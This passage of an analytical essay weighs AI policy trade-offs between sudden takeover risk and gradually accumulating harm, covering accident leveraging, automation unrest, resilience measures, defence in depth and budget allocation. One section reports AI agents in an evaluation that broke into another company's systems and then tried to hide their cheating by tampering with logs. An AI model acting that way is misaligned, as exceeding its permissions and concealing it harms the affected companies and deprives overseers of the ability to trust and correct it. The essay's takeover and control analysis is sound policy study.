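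A believer in the accumulative model can use their argument to explain how restriction could add to accumulating harm, but by their own estimate that harm would probably stop short of an existential catastrophe. Anyone who wants to weigh it against a takeover needs a separate reason to think that concentrated power could become permanent. Kulveit and colleagues offer one by arguing that a government or company that no longer needs people's work has less reason to give power back. The evidence is also limited, because Windows worms show that a shared product can spread a fault but are not evidence about political power.

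A regulator could reduce the conflict by licensing only a few developers but requiring them to sell access on equal terms and admit outside examiners. The developers would then have less power over everyone else, but customers would still depend on a few models, so the danger of a shared flaw would remain.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing openness "cautiously" and being ready to change course. But a government that changes course can only stop future open releases, not withdraw models already released. Lifting a restriction is easier in principle, although companies that profit from it will lobby to keep it. This asymmetry is a reason to decide one model at a time. Publishing a model that is clearly too weak to take part in a takeover adds little decisive risk and preserves some competition. The two aims conflict for models near the frontier, where tests are least reliable, because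 a release that preserves competition may also add to decisive risk.

### Accidents that might have led to a ban

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue in *AI Survival Stories* that preventing accidents could also backfire, because a serious accident could make it easier to ban AI research, which is one of the ways they think humanity might survive AI. A ban is hard to achieve because people disagree about the danger, AI is profitable, and a country that stops alone leaves its rivals free to continue. An accident could change minds and give rivals something specific to agree to ban.

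They illustrate the problem with the "Crucial Scenario". A developer builds a system capable of destroying a small city, and a safety technology stops it. Because the city survives, nobody intervenes, and AI companies go on to build a more powerful system, which gets past the safety technology and destroys humanity. Without the technology, the city would have been destroyed, but the shock might have led to a ban in time.

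Cappelen and colleagues don't conclude that people should stop preventing accidents. A given accident may have almost no chance of causing a ban, and preventing it avoids the harm. They recommend "accident leveraging", working to turn an accident or near accident into a ban. They add that people who take this approach may have reason to prefer making companies liable for damage over requiring licences, because liability prevents fewer accidents. That preference would conflict with the licensing schemes that the decisive model otherwise favours.

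The hidden cost of preventing an accident is

chance that the accident would cause a ban × reduction in existential risk from the ban

Suppose small accidents have a 1% chance of leading to a ban, and a ban would lower the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points. Preventing those accidents then raises the expected risk by 0.1 points. In a world of 8 billion people, that is an expected loss of 8 million lives, so the argument holds even if a ban is unlikely. But developers who learn to prevent small accidents may also become better at preventing large ones. If that learning lowers the risk by 0.1 points, the two effects cancel, though nobody can estimate either effect that precisely.

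The historical record is mixed on whether accidents lead to lasting limits on a technology. Cappelen and colleagues cite the Hindenburg disaster, which ended the development of airships, and the accident at Three Mile Island, after which no American nuclear plant was "constructed from scratch". Yet two new reactors at an existing plant in Georgia began operating in 2023 and 2024. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that cars and air pollution kill far more people but have not led to bans, and that none of their successful examples has shaped a technology for a thousand years.

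This argument is mostly about a conflict between two protections against a takeover. It applies to the accumulative model because resilience can also weaken the case for legislation. A hospital that recovers from an AI attack in two hours gives legislators less reason to act than one that closes for a month. But accidents are a poor guide to accumulating harm because, as Vredenburgh replies, a slowly weakening system may have no accidents until it is close to failure. In that case, failing to prevent small harms would do damage without leading to a ban.

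Vredenburgh also has a moral objection. A regulator who relaxes safety rules in the hope that an accident will win support for a ban intends the harm as a way of benefiting others, and so treats the victims as a "mere means". The doctrine of double effect distinguishes harm that people intend from harm they only foresee, so under it a regulator who relaxed the rules for economic growth would not be using anyone in this way. But then nobody would be aiming for an accident severe enough to cause a ban and mild enough to survive. Vredenburgh concludes that if decision-makers respect this moral limit, survival will depend largely on luck.

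In *Responses to Critics*, Cappelen and colleagues say that leveraging accidents involves neither causing them nor, in the morally relevant sense, allowing them. This is a good defence of a campaigner who drafts a law and waits for the moment to propose it, but a weaker defence of a legislator who chooses liability over licensing partly because liability prevents fewer accidents.

### The July 2026 incident as a test

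OpenAI's agents caused a real warning accident in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. The journalist Yuqing Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate hearing that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the break-in. The agents also spent days trying to conceal that they had cheated, including by interfering with logs.

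Cappelen and colleagues expect an accident to promote a ban if it is large, AI clearly caused it, and developers could not easily have avoided it by adjusting the system. AI clearly caused this accident, but it was small compared with the destruction of a city, and a company could present it as a containment fault that engineers can fix. By these criteria, it was unlikely to lead to a ban, and none has followed.

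The breach did lead to investigations and at least one lawsuit. By early August, 15 state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve its records of the breach (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Senators of both parties demanded information in September (ABC News, 2026, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach*). An advocacy group sued on September 29 for an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computers without permission. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", Liu reports. These responses are easy to attribute to the breach because they directly concern it.

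The White House accord of September 29 is harder to attribute. President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a one-page agreement on "four layers of controls and auditing", with outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the agreement is voluntary. Basu (2026) describes it in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as Washington's response to a series of safety failures.

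Other causes also contributed. On June 2, weeks before the break-in, Trump signed an order creating a voluntary review of models before release (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026). Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, cited both the breach and recent warnings about existential risk in support of his inquiry into OpenAI (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026). The incident probably sped up a policy that was already under way, but it is unclear by how much.

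At the hearing, the main objection to slowing down was the one Cappelen and colleagues predict. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," Senator Joni Ernst said. Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that a government that restricts the internet as severely as China's would let AI agents operate unchecked. Days later, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

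The case modestly supports the idea that accidents create political pressure. So far that pressure has led mainly to audits, investigations and liability proposals, which would make the next accident less likely. Very little of it has gone toward a ban.

The case also suggests that much of the conflict could be avoided if the law made developers publish serious near misses. Developers could then prevent the harm, and the public would still get the warning. Cappelen and colleagues think that a near accident might be enough to persuade people, but it can persuade only those who hear about it, and Senator Andy Kim worried at the hearing that companies may never report many incidents. A near miss would probably alarm people less than a disaster, so it would create less pressure.

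### Anger over automation

Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred doubt that a usable accident will come in time, because a misaligned system might behave well until it was strong enough to take over. *Automation and Its Discontents*, their reply to Cappelen and colleagues in the same journal, proposes using anger over lost jobs instead. If AI replaced workers quickly and in many countries at once, unions and threatened businesses could demand an international ban on more capable AI. A ban meant to protect jobs would also protect humanity from a takeover.

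This plan depends on jobs disappearing quickly. If they disappear gradually, governments can calm people with small concessions, and workers may blame themselves for failing to retrain. "Workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion," Sterri and Skjelbred write. They therefore suggest that campaigners may have reason, in the short run, to support faster automation and oppose policies that soften it, such as labour protections, taxes on AI and a universal basic income.

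These are much the same cushioning measures that people worried about accumulating harm tend to recommend. They would weaken protection from a sudden catastrophe only if, without them, job losses would bring large numbers of people into politics and those people would demand an end to frontier research rather than compensation or protection for their own jobs. The resulting ban would also have to hold in every country able to build a dangerous system, and come before anyone built one. If these four steps had invented chances of 50%, 20%, 10% and 50%, each given the ones before it, the chance of a successful ban would be 0.5%. Cushioning could reduce it by no more than that.

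Some evidence supports the beginning of this chain. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that public concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about nearby harms such as lost jobs, and that talk of extinction has not produced lasting mobilisation. But concern in a message test does not show that people would join a general strike.

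The later steps look weaker. Cappelen and colleagues know of no good example of labour unrest permanently ending automation in a whole field. The Luddites failed to stop textile machinery in England. The nearest exception is New Jersey, which still forbids drivers to pump their own gasoline. Angry workers in the United States have little influence on Chinese policy, and a country that refused to join a ban could expect faster growth. Rapid automation would also make economies more dependent on AI, which would make a ban harder to impose.

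Timing is another difficulty. Sterri and Skjelbred expect mass automation to come before the most dangerous systems, because investors want to see products earning money before they pay for the next generation. That is plausible as a general tendency, but leading companies now hold models stronger than any they sell, so a dangerous system could exist before it affected the labour market. The job data also don't show the rapid shock that their argument depends on. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread job losses in the United States, and the trouble falls mainly on young people trying to enter exposed occupations, who have no workmates to organise with if they are never hired.

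Sterri and Skjelbred acknowledge serious risks in their plan. Mass unemployment could increase the number of skilled people willing to use AI for atrocities, raise the danger of war, and bring authoritarian governments to power, which would make an international ban less likely. They also admit that the plan might defeat itself if it became public, since one part of the AI safety movement would be speeding up automation while another organised the workers it harmed.

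Leaving people who lose their jobs without help would cause immediate hardship and create several new dangers in return for a small chance of a ban. Cushioning job losses probably does little to weaken protection against a sudden catastrophe. It could even strengthen that protection if it keeps politics stable enough for governments to reach agreements with each other.

### Reliable AI and the replacement of people

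Technical alignment could speed up gradual disempowerment by making AI a better substitute for people. An employer who considers replacing a worker has to count the cost of the AI's mistakes and misconduct as well as its price. Take again an insurance claim that a person handles for $30 and an AI for $10. If the AI does something unauthorised in one claim out of 100, and each case costs the insurer $2,500, the expected cost is

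$10 + (0.01 × $2,500) = $35

and the insurer keeps the person. If alignment research cuts the rate to one in 1,000, the expected cost falls to $12.50, and the insurer has good reason to replace the person.

This mechanism has some support. Sterri and Skjelbred note that training on human ratings, a standard alignment technique, has arguably been crucial to making AI reliable enough to sell. Narayanan and Kapoor call the gap between what AI can do and what it does reliably a major barrier to useful agents. One of their examples is a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It scored well in the developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. However, alignment is only part of reliability, because a system with good goals can still make mistakes, and the sepsis tool's failure had nothing to do with bad goals.

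Better alignment might also eliminate the jobs that automation creates. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to make up a growing share of human work, but companies would need fewer people to do this if they could trust their systems without supervision.

Leaving AI unaligned would be a poor way to protect human influence, though. Companies under competitive pressure may replace people with unreliable systems anyway, and accept the damage when others bear part of it. Basu reports that on the day of the White House accord, about two months after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI unveiled products designed to make AI more independent in everyday life. This is evidence of what a company will sell, but it doesn't show how readily customers will use it. But if misbehaviour delays replacement by only a year or two, people gain little time and end up with worse systems.

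Aligned AI could also help people keep their influence. A tenant could ask an AI adviser to check a lease, find an unlawful clause and draft an appeal. A citizens' group could use AI to examine a government budget that no volunteer has time to read. These uses, like the AI delegates that Kulveit and colleagues propose, depend on AI that serves its user even when the company that built it would profit if it didn't.

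It therefore matters whose intentions the system serves. The tenant's landlord can buy the same kind of adviser, and probably a better one. If developers align their systems mainly with large customers, alignment will strengthen those who already have power. It can help everyone else only if they have access to comparable systems that are loyal to them.

A funder can account for this and still support alignment work. Companies already have a commercial reason to make agents dependable at office work, so charitable money adds less there, and it also does the most to speed up the replacement of workers. Methods for detecting hidden goals, or for checking whether an adviser secretly favours its maker, do more for safety and influence relative to their effect on jobs. They will still speed up replacement somewhat, because employers will trust a system more once it has passed a good test for hidden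 goals.

### Do existential warnings distract from present harms?

Critics of existential warnings argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is doing now. If they are right, campaigning against a sudden takeover could let discrimination, job losses and false information accumulate unnoticed. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the critics' claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total.

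The researchers ran the first study in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. Three treatment groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about existential risks, one about immediate harms and one about benefits. A control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not tone. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

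The existential headlines did raise concern about existential risk. On a scale from 1 to 5, they increased people's rating of AI's capability to cause such harm by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms:

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (first study) | +0.12 |
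| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (second study) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occur (1 to 10) | −0.42 (second study) | +0.11 |

Only the fall of 0.42 supports the critics. It narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers adjusted for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the third study. The adjustment matters because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5% level, that many tests would produce three or four apparent effects by chance if none were real. Of the results in the table, only the rise of 0.18 remained significant after adjustment, and it is evidence against the critics' view. Participants in all groups also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

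This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people care less about present harms, but much weaker evidence about institutions. A participant can rate both dangers highly, but a legislative committee has limited time for hearings, and a foundation that funds one project has less money for another. The experiments also measured reactions shortly after a single reading, whereas the critics are worried about years of coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's results weaken the claim that individuals are distracted, but leave open whether funding, expertise and regulators' attention are diverted.

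Even if institutions did neglect present harms, warnings about existential risk might not be the cause. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the claim that these warnings contributed to hype and investment. It offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then led to more worry about existential risk. Timing alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

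The Senate hearing on "rogue" AI is a small example of attention to one danger helping with the other, because senators also heard about an ordinary problem of resilience. Kurt Gaudette, a witness from the security firm Dragos, described an AI-assisted attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, that failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. He said that many small and midsize American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks.

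### Conflicts that more money would not remove

Two measures compete for money if paying for one leaves less for the other. They conflict in mechanism if one directly increases the danger the other is meant to reduce. Suppose a $10 million programme lowers decisive risk by 0.05 percentage points. If it has no effect on accumulative risk, the only downside is that the $10 million can't be spent on something else. If it also raises accumulative risk by 0.02 points, the net benefit is 0.03 points, however large the overall budget is.

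The dispute over attention is mostly about competition for staff time. Legislators and regulators with more staff could deal with both dangers, and warning of a takeover does not make a biased lending model more harmful. Restricting a frontier model and publishing it are directly in conflict, because nobody can do both with the same weights. Alignment research has a side effect on jobs, and the size of that effect depends on which research a funder chooses. The arguments about accidents and unrest also describe real mechanisms, but each depends on a lasting worldwide ban, which neither accidents nor unrest seem likely to produce.

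Splitting a budget between two measures is reasonable when they only compete for money, but it can be wasteful when they work against each other. A government that spent half its money preventing the release of powerful models and half helping developers publish them would undo much of its own work.

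## Which measures help whichever model is right?

Some measures may reduce both dangers, so a funder could support them without first deciding which model to believe. Such a measure must meet two requirements. It must make a necessary step less likely in each model's chain of events, and it must not make either catastrophe more likely in some other way. Teaching nurses to sort patients by hand fails the first requirement because a takeover doesn't depend on whether they can. Licensing only two AI developers might fail the second because it could leave them with too much power.

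A measure can pass the test however small its effect and whatever its cost. It could, for example, reduce one risk by a tenth and the other by a thousandth. To be a no-regret measure, meaning one worth taking whichever model is right, it must also be worth its cost under the model in which it helps less.

### Four groups of resilience policy

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor sort proposals for resilience into four groups:

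- protecting the foundations of democracy that AI may weaken, such as a free press and fair labour markets
- building the capacity that other measures need, through research funding, transparency rules and technical experts in government
- direct protections, such as early warning systems, defences against known AI risks, compulsory reporting of harmful events, and legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers
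- promoting competition (including through open model releases), making AI widely available for defence, and dividing regulation among several bodies

They call the first three groups "no regret" but not the last, because its measures could make a superintelligence harder to control.

Open release of a frontier model fails the test, because it preserves competition but puts a powerful system permanently beyond anyone's control. Narayanan and Kapoor think compromise on such measures is "unlikely to work". But other measures in the same group can avoid this loss of control. For example, a developer can let software companies use a strong model to repair their products without publishing its weights, which gives those companies much of the benefit of open release.

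Some measures in the other groups also don't fully deserve the "no regret" label. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor propose giving defenders incentives to adopt AI. An AI tool that repairs a power company's software needs deep access to that software, which a misaligned system could exploit. The incentive deserves the label only if the company limits what the tool can do without human approval.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that accumulated harms would be existential. Their label therefore means that a policy is useful whether or not superintelligence arrives, which is weaker than saying it reduces existential risk under both models.

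### Six measures

| Measure | Link cut under the decisive model | Link cut under the accumulative model | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Near misses reveal a loss of control while systems are still weak enough to stop | Others fix a fault before it causes the same harm again | Nobody may act on the reports |
| Developer transparency | Outsiders can challenge a claim that a dangerous model is safe | Customers and regulators learn how a model fails before relying on it | Disclosure may help rivals catch up |
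| Technical expertise in government | Officials can recognise a dangerous system and justify blocking it | Officials can see damage spreading between sectors | Experts may have no power to act |
| Cyber defence of critical services | An escaped system finds it harder to seize infrastructure | Attackers cause fewer blackouts and other shocks | A superhuman attacker may get through anyway |
| DNA synthesis screening | A hostile system finds it harder to obtain a pathogen | AI-assisted attackers cause fewer outbreaks | Screening may miss redesigned sequences |
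| Slower AI development | Researchers have longer to solve alignment | Institutions have longer to adapt and repair damage | Countries may cheat |

Like tests before release, reporting, transparency and expertise break no link in either chain until someone with the power to act does so.

Better information can still help quickly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* judges that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. If so, a report from one company can show others which known precaution they have neglected. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, gave every developer a reason to check whether agents in its own evaluations could reach the internet. Reporting will help less with slow harms, because they seldom produce an incident to report.

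Narayanan and Kapoor call transparency "unconditionally helpful", which is slightly too strong. When a company publishes its reasons for thinking a model is safe, critics can check them. But publishing the training method behind a new capability may help a careless rival build an equally dangerous model sooner. Transparency about safety evidence helps under either model of risk, and embedded assessors can examine some of what is too sensitive to publish.

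People with very different expectations of AI already agree on much of this. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) with Daniel Kokotajlo and two of his co-writers on *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligent AI leads to extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Both sides support compulsory disclosure of safety measures, independent audits, stronger whistleblower protections and more technical expertise in government. They also agree that current AI should not autonomously control critical systems, a limit that defensive AI tools need.

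This is fairly good evidence that the case for these measures doesn't depend on expecting a takeover. It is weaker evidence about the accumulative model, since neither side was defending that model.

Cyber defence has a more direct effect. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that hardening infrastructure against human attackers would also protect it against a misaligned system. In Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario, the same work on power grids could stop the attack that sets off the collapse. The overlap is smaller for other targets. A hospital's network probably matters little to a system attempting a takeover. An AI company's own servers, which hold its models and run its internal agents, matter a great deal to the risk of a takeover and much less to the build-up of harm elsewhere. For a funder who wants to reduce risk under both models, power and communications are better systems to defend than most.

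The money also has to pay for repairs. New models have increased the number of real flaws found in some critical software by over 1,000%, according to the Singapore Consensus. With that increase, a team that used to find and repair 100 flaws a month would now find at least 1,100, and its backlog would grow by at least 1,000 a month unless it made repairs faster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers can use the same tools to find flaws, so finding more flaws without repairing them may leave the defender no safer.

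DNA synthesis screening protects against a narrower danger. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can check an order before they turn a digital sequence into a physical molecule. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes this step as a natural place for a safeguard, but also explains how the safeguard could fail. Screening has relied largely on comparing orders with known dangerous sequences. AI can help someone redesign a sequence so that it looks quite different but does the same thing, and the comparison may miss it. Laboratories can also increasingly make DNA on benchtop machines, which may bypass a supplier's checks.

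Even excellent screening blocks only one route to catastrophe. If engineered pathogens accounted for a fifth of decisive risk and screening stopped 90% of attempts, total decisive risk would fall by 18%, or by less if a hostile system could switch to another method. Screening still looks worth funding, partly because it helps whether or not an attacker used AI, as Kapoor and Narayanan point out.

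Slower development could reduce both risks much more. Rodriguez and Cox describe *AI 2040: Plan A*, a 2026 scenario by Kokotajlo's team in which the United States and China make a verified deal to prevent runaway AI progress. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a cautious decade in which people solve alignment, spread the technology's power widely and keep the process reversible. Solving alignment addresses the decisive risk, and spreading power addresses part of the accumulative risk.

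A slowdown might even stop harm from accumulating. Suppose AI does 10 units of damage a year to a country's institutions, which can repair 6, so the damage grows by 4 a year. If slower development cuts new damage to 5 units a year, the institutions can repair damage faster than it occurs. But a limit on frontier models alone might not achieve this, because companies would keep finding new uses for the models they already had.

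Enforcement is the main difficulty with slowing development. 80,000 Hours' interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, spends almost 40 minutes on enforcing a slowdown and the problem of cheating, including whether "mutually assured compute destruction" would work. A threat to destroy a rival's data centres might deter cheating, but it could also start a war. Slower development helps whichever model is right only if countries can enforce it without creating a similar danger, and nobody has yet shown that they can.

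### Defence in depth

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use their three layers of defence (prevention, response and resilience) to argue for funding several kinds of protection even against a single danger. The danger causes extinction only if all three layers fail, so the probability of extinction is

p = c × g × e

where c is the probability that the danger causes a catastrophe, g the probability that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e the probability that the global catastrophe then causes extinction. With invented values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5,

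0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05

or 5%. Halving any one of the factors halves the result to 2.5%.

Proportional changes therefore matter more than absolute ones. Lowering c by 0.1 halves the risk, but lowering g by 0.1 only reduces it to 4%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise asking which factor a given budget could halve the most times. The cheapest improvements to any one layer eventually run out, and spending on another layer then reduces risk more per dollar, so a large budget should usually cover all three. A small budget may run out before that point, in which case it is best spent on one layer.

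This reasoning could fail if a superintelligent adversary defeated all the layers together. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify hostile AI as an "agency risk", in which something deliberately tries to reach everyone and can anticipate the survivors' plans. If such a system got past prevention, g and e might both be close to 1. The risk in the example would then be about 20% instead of 5%, and spending on the later layers would achieve almost nothing. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise against spending on a factor that is stuck near 1.

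Their formula allows for this, because g and e are the chances of failure given that the earlier layers have already failed. The mistake is to estimate each layer separately. Suppose half of all dangerous systems are weak and get through any layer 10% of the time, while the other half are strong and get through 90% of the time. Each layer tested alone stops half of the systems, which suggests that 0.5³, or 12.5%, would get through all three. The true share is

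(0.1³ + 0.9³) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.365

or about 36.5%, because the systems that reach the second and third layers are mostly strong ones. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) makes a similar point about alignment techniques: using several adds no protection if they all fail under the same conditions.

Researchers disagree about how close the last factor is to 1. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project predicts that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years, and that the resulting models will make calculations about what AI cannot do "moot". RAND researchers found that AI could cause human extinction but that doing so would be extremely difficult, according to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*. That is a reason to put e below 1 for extinction, but a weaker one for permanent disempowerment, since a system could take control of civilisation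 without killing everyone.

The answer also depends on when a takeover attempt comes. In the Asterisk essay, the *AI 2027* writers accept that other controls can help with weaker systems even if alignment fails, but they expect those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. Response and resilience are therefore worth funding against an early, clumsy attempt, but most protection against a far stronger system has to come from prevention.

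Accumulating harm might make a takeover more likely, and the effect could be large if it weakened every layer at once. If accumulated harm raised each factor in the earlier example by a fifth, the risk would rise from 5% to

0.24 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.086

or 8.6%. Measures that protect institutions might therefore lower decisive risk as well. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, likewise argues that a civilisation that deals well with lesser catastrophes would be better placed to face an extinction-level one. This is plausible, but nobody has measured the effect. It also shrinks if the adversary is so strong that g and e are already near 1, because only prevention can then get worse.

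Different kinds of resilience can also conflict. *No Place to Hide?* (2026), a study of which places could best withstand various global catastrophes, identifies isolation, self-sufficiency, good governance and decentralisation as common advantages, but finds that many of them are in tension. Even Australia, which appeared resilient to the widest range of disasters, would need trade and international cooperation. A country that cut its foreign ties to protect itself from shocks could make an international agreement on AI harder to reach.

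### Who decides in a tiered framework?

Kasirzadeh's tiered framework would help under either model by linking the bodies that monitor each sector to a central authority that oversees advanced AI. She would build it on existing governance structures and add new ways of tracking accumulated harm.

The two tiers would need much of the same information. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network, the health regulator learns that the hospital is vulnerable, and the central authority learns what the agent can do. Incident reporting and technical expertise would therefore help both tiers.

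Kasirzadeh doesn't specify who would settle disagreements between the tiers. Suppose a new model is extremely good at finding software flaws. The energy regulator wants power companies to have it next week so they can repair their systems, but the central authority wants to withhold it until testers have checked it for hidden goals. Or suppose a health regulator wants to withdraw an older model that gives dangerous medical advice, but the central authority sees no reason to act because the model is much too weak to attempt a takeover.

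If 11 bodies each had a veto and each wrongly objected to 5% of harmless AI models, independently of the others, together they would block about 43% of those models. Giving the central authority the final say on everything would avoid this, but it would concentrate power and in effect settle every dispute between the two risk models in favour of the decisive one.

A more workable rule would divide authority by whether people can undo a mistake. The central authority would decide whether a developer may run or release a frontier model, since nobody can reverse a successful takeover or recall published weights. Sector regulators would decide how their own sectors use approved models, because they can usually change those decisions later. In an emergency, the central authority could suspend a model for a few days, and a court would have to approve any extension. The short limit matters because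 hospitals and power companies may depend on the model.

Under this rule, the health regulator could ban the older model from medicine without anyone else's permission. The central authority would overrule the energy regulator, but it could let the developer check the power companies' software on secure computers. The rule would still require many agencies to cooperate closely, and Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that the US government is good at that. They blame veto points and procedures that have accumulated over decades.

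### Does the overlap make the choice unimportant?

The overlap looks large when judged by the number of shared measures. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* contrasts a future in which society adapts to AI much as it did to earlier technologies with one in which superintelligence develops at unprecedented speed. OpenAI recommends most of the same measures for both. But it expects typical regulation to achieve little in the superintelligence case, and thinks governments and companies would need to be more inventive.

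The overlap is much smaller when measured by how much risk is removed. Reporting, transparency and expertise are fairly cheap, and they mainly help other measures work. Cyber defence and DNA screening block particular routes to catastrophe. None of these gives a powerful system good goals, and none does much to preserve people's influence if AI replaces them without an accident or attack. Of the six measures, only slower development might greatly reduce both dangers, but it is also the most expensive and the hardest to enforce.

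Some people would put nearly all the effort into preventing extinction. In Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, a contributor to *Gradual Disempowerment* calls for an international ban, arguing that extinction could come quickly through a rogue AI or more gradually. All other efforts at resilience, the contributor writes, "are meaningless if humanity goes extinct". This is a fair criticism of measures that only soften lesser harms, but not of defences that help contain a hostile system, since containment is one way to prevent extinction.

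The cheaper shared measures are far from fully funded. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan could not point to any concrete federal action on transparency, auditing or legal protection for safety researchers, although both camps wanted all of them. Voluntary agreements and bills have followed, but none of the three major bills is law. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions a British grant programme of up to £4 million for protecting societal systems from AI. By comparison, private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024.

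A foundation with a few million dollars could therefore spend all of it on shared measures without choosing between the two risk models. With a few billion, it would probably run out of cheap shared measures and have to decide how to divide money between alignment research and protecting people's economic and political influence. A government has to choose sooner, because it must decide whether developers may publish the weights of frontier models, and doing nothing allows them to.

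## How should a budget be divided if each model has a known probability?

Suppose a foundation has already paid for the cheap measures that help under both models. Its staff assign a probability of two thirds to the decisive model and one third to the accumulative one, so they plan to split the remaining money two to one. Even if those probabilities were exactly right, the split could be a poor one, because the foundation also needs to know how much risk the next dollar would remove in each part of the budget.

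A likely danger can still deserve very little money if nobody has a workable idea for reducing it, or if a single $5 million programme would remove nearly all of it. The right share therefore depends on tractability (how much risk a given sum removes), how quickly the good opportunities run out, and how much others already spend.

### The equal-marginal-value rule

The marginal value of spending is the reduction in risk from the next unit of money or effort. Suppose the foundation's last $1 million for alignment research lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, while its last $1 million for protecting institutions lowers it by 0.03 points. Moving $1 million from alignment to institutions would lower the total risk by about 0.02 points at no extra cost. The foundation should keep moving money until the last $1 million lowers risk by the same amount in both areas. Each move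 narrows the gap, because the best institutional projects are funded first and the weakest alignment projects are cut first.

In symbols, let D(x) be the decisive risk that remains after x units of spending, A(y) the accumulative risk that remains after y units, and M the whole budget. The total risk is

R(x) = D(x) + A(M − x)

and it is lowest where its slope is zero, which means

D′(x) = A′(M − x)

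The rule depends on how much risk the last dollar spent on each side removes, not on the average per dollar. Even if alignment research has removed far more risk per dollar so far than anything else, the next dollar might remove more risk elsewhere.

The two sides can't always be made equal. If the first unit spent on one danger would achieve less than the last unit spent on the other, the whole budget should go to the other. The rule also assumes diminishing returns, but some projects have increasing returns. A backup communications network for a power grid may be useless until it reaches every control room. If such a project needs 8 units and the budget is 10, giving it 5 achieves nothing, so the foundation should fund it fully or not at all.

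### A worked budget

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A foundation has 10 units to spend and gives credence of 2/3 to the decisive model and 1/3 to the accumulative one. For simplicity, exactly one model is correct. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if nothing is spent on the risk that the correct model describes, and it falls in proportion to e^(−0.2x) when the foundation spends x units on that risk. Each unit therefore removes about 18% of the remaining risk. The first unit lowers the risk from 15% to 12.3%, the second lowers it to 10.1%, and the tenth removes less than half a percentage point.

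Multiplying each 15% by its credence gives 10 points of decisive risk and 5 points of accumulative risk. With x units on the decisive side, the total is

R = 0.10 × e^(−0.2x) + 0.05 × e^(−0.2(10 − x))

The next unit on the decisive side cuts risk at a rate of 0.02 × e^(−0.2x), and the next unit on the other side at 0.01 × e^(−0.2(10 − x)). Setting the two rates equal gives

e^(0.2(2x − 10)) = 2

so 2x − 10 = ln 2 ÷ 0.2 ≈ 3.47, and x ≈ 6.7. The best split is about 6.7 units to 3.3.

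| Decisive / accumulative units | Decisive risk left | Accumulative risk left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 0 | 1.4% | 5.0% | 6.4% |
| 6.7 / 3.3 | 2.6% | 2.6% | 5.2% |
| 5 / 5 | 3.7% | 1.8% | 5.5% |
| 0 / 10 | 10.0% | 0.7% | 10.7% |

An even split is only 0.3 points worse than the best split, so a foundation that gets the shares slightly wrong loses little. Putting the whole budget on the less likely model leads to a much larger loss.

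The best split happens to be almost exactly two to one, like the credences, but this is a coincidence of the budget's size. What stays fixed is the gap of 3.47 units between the two sides. A foundation with only 3 units should spend all of them on the decisive side, and one with 30 should spend 16.7 and 13.3, which is much closer to even. For a budget of M units and a credence p in the decisive model, the best amount for the decisive side is

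x = M/2 + ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) ÷ 0.4

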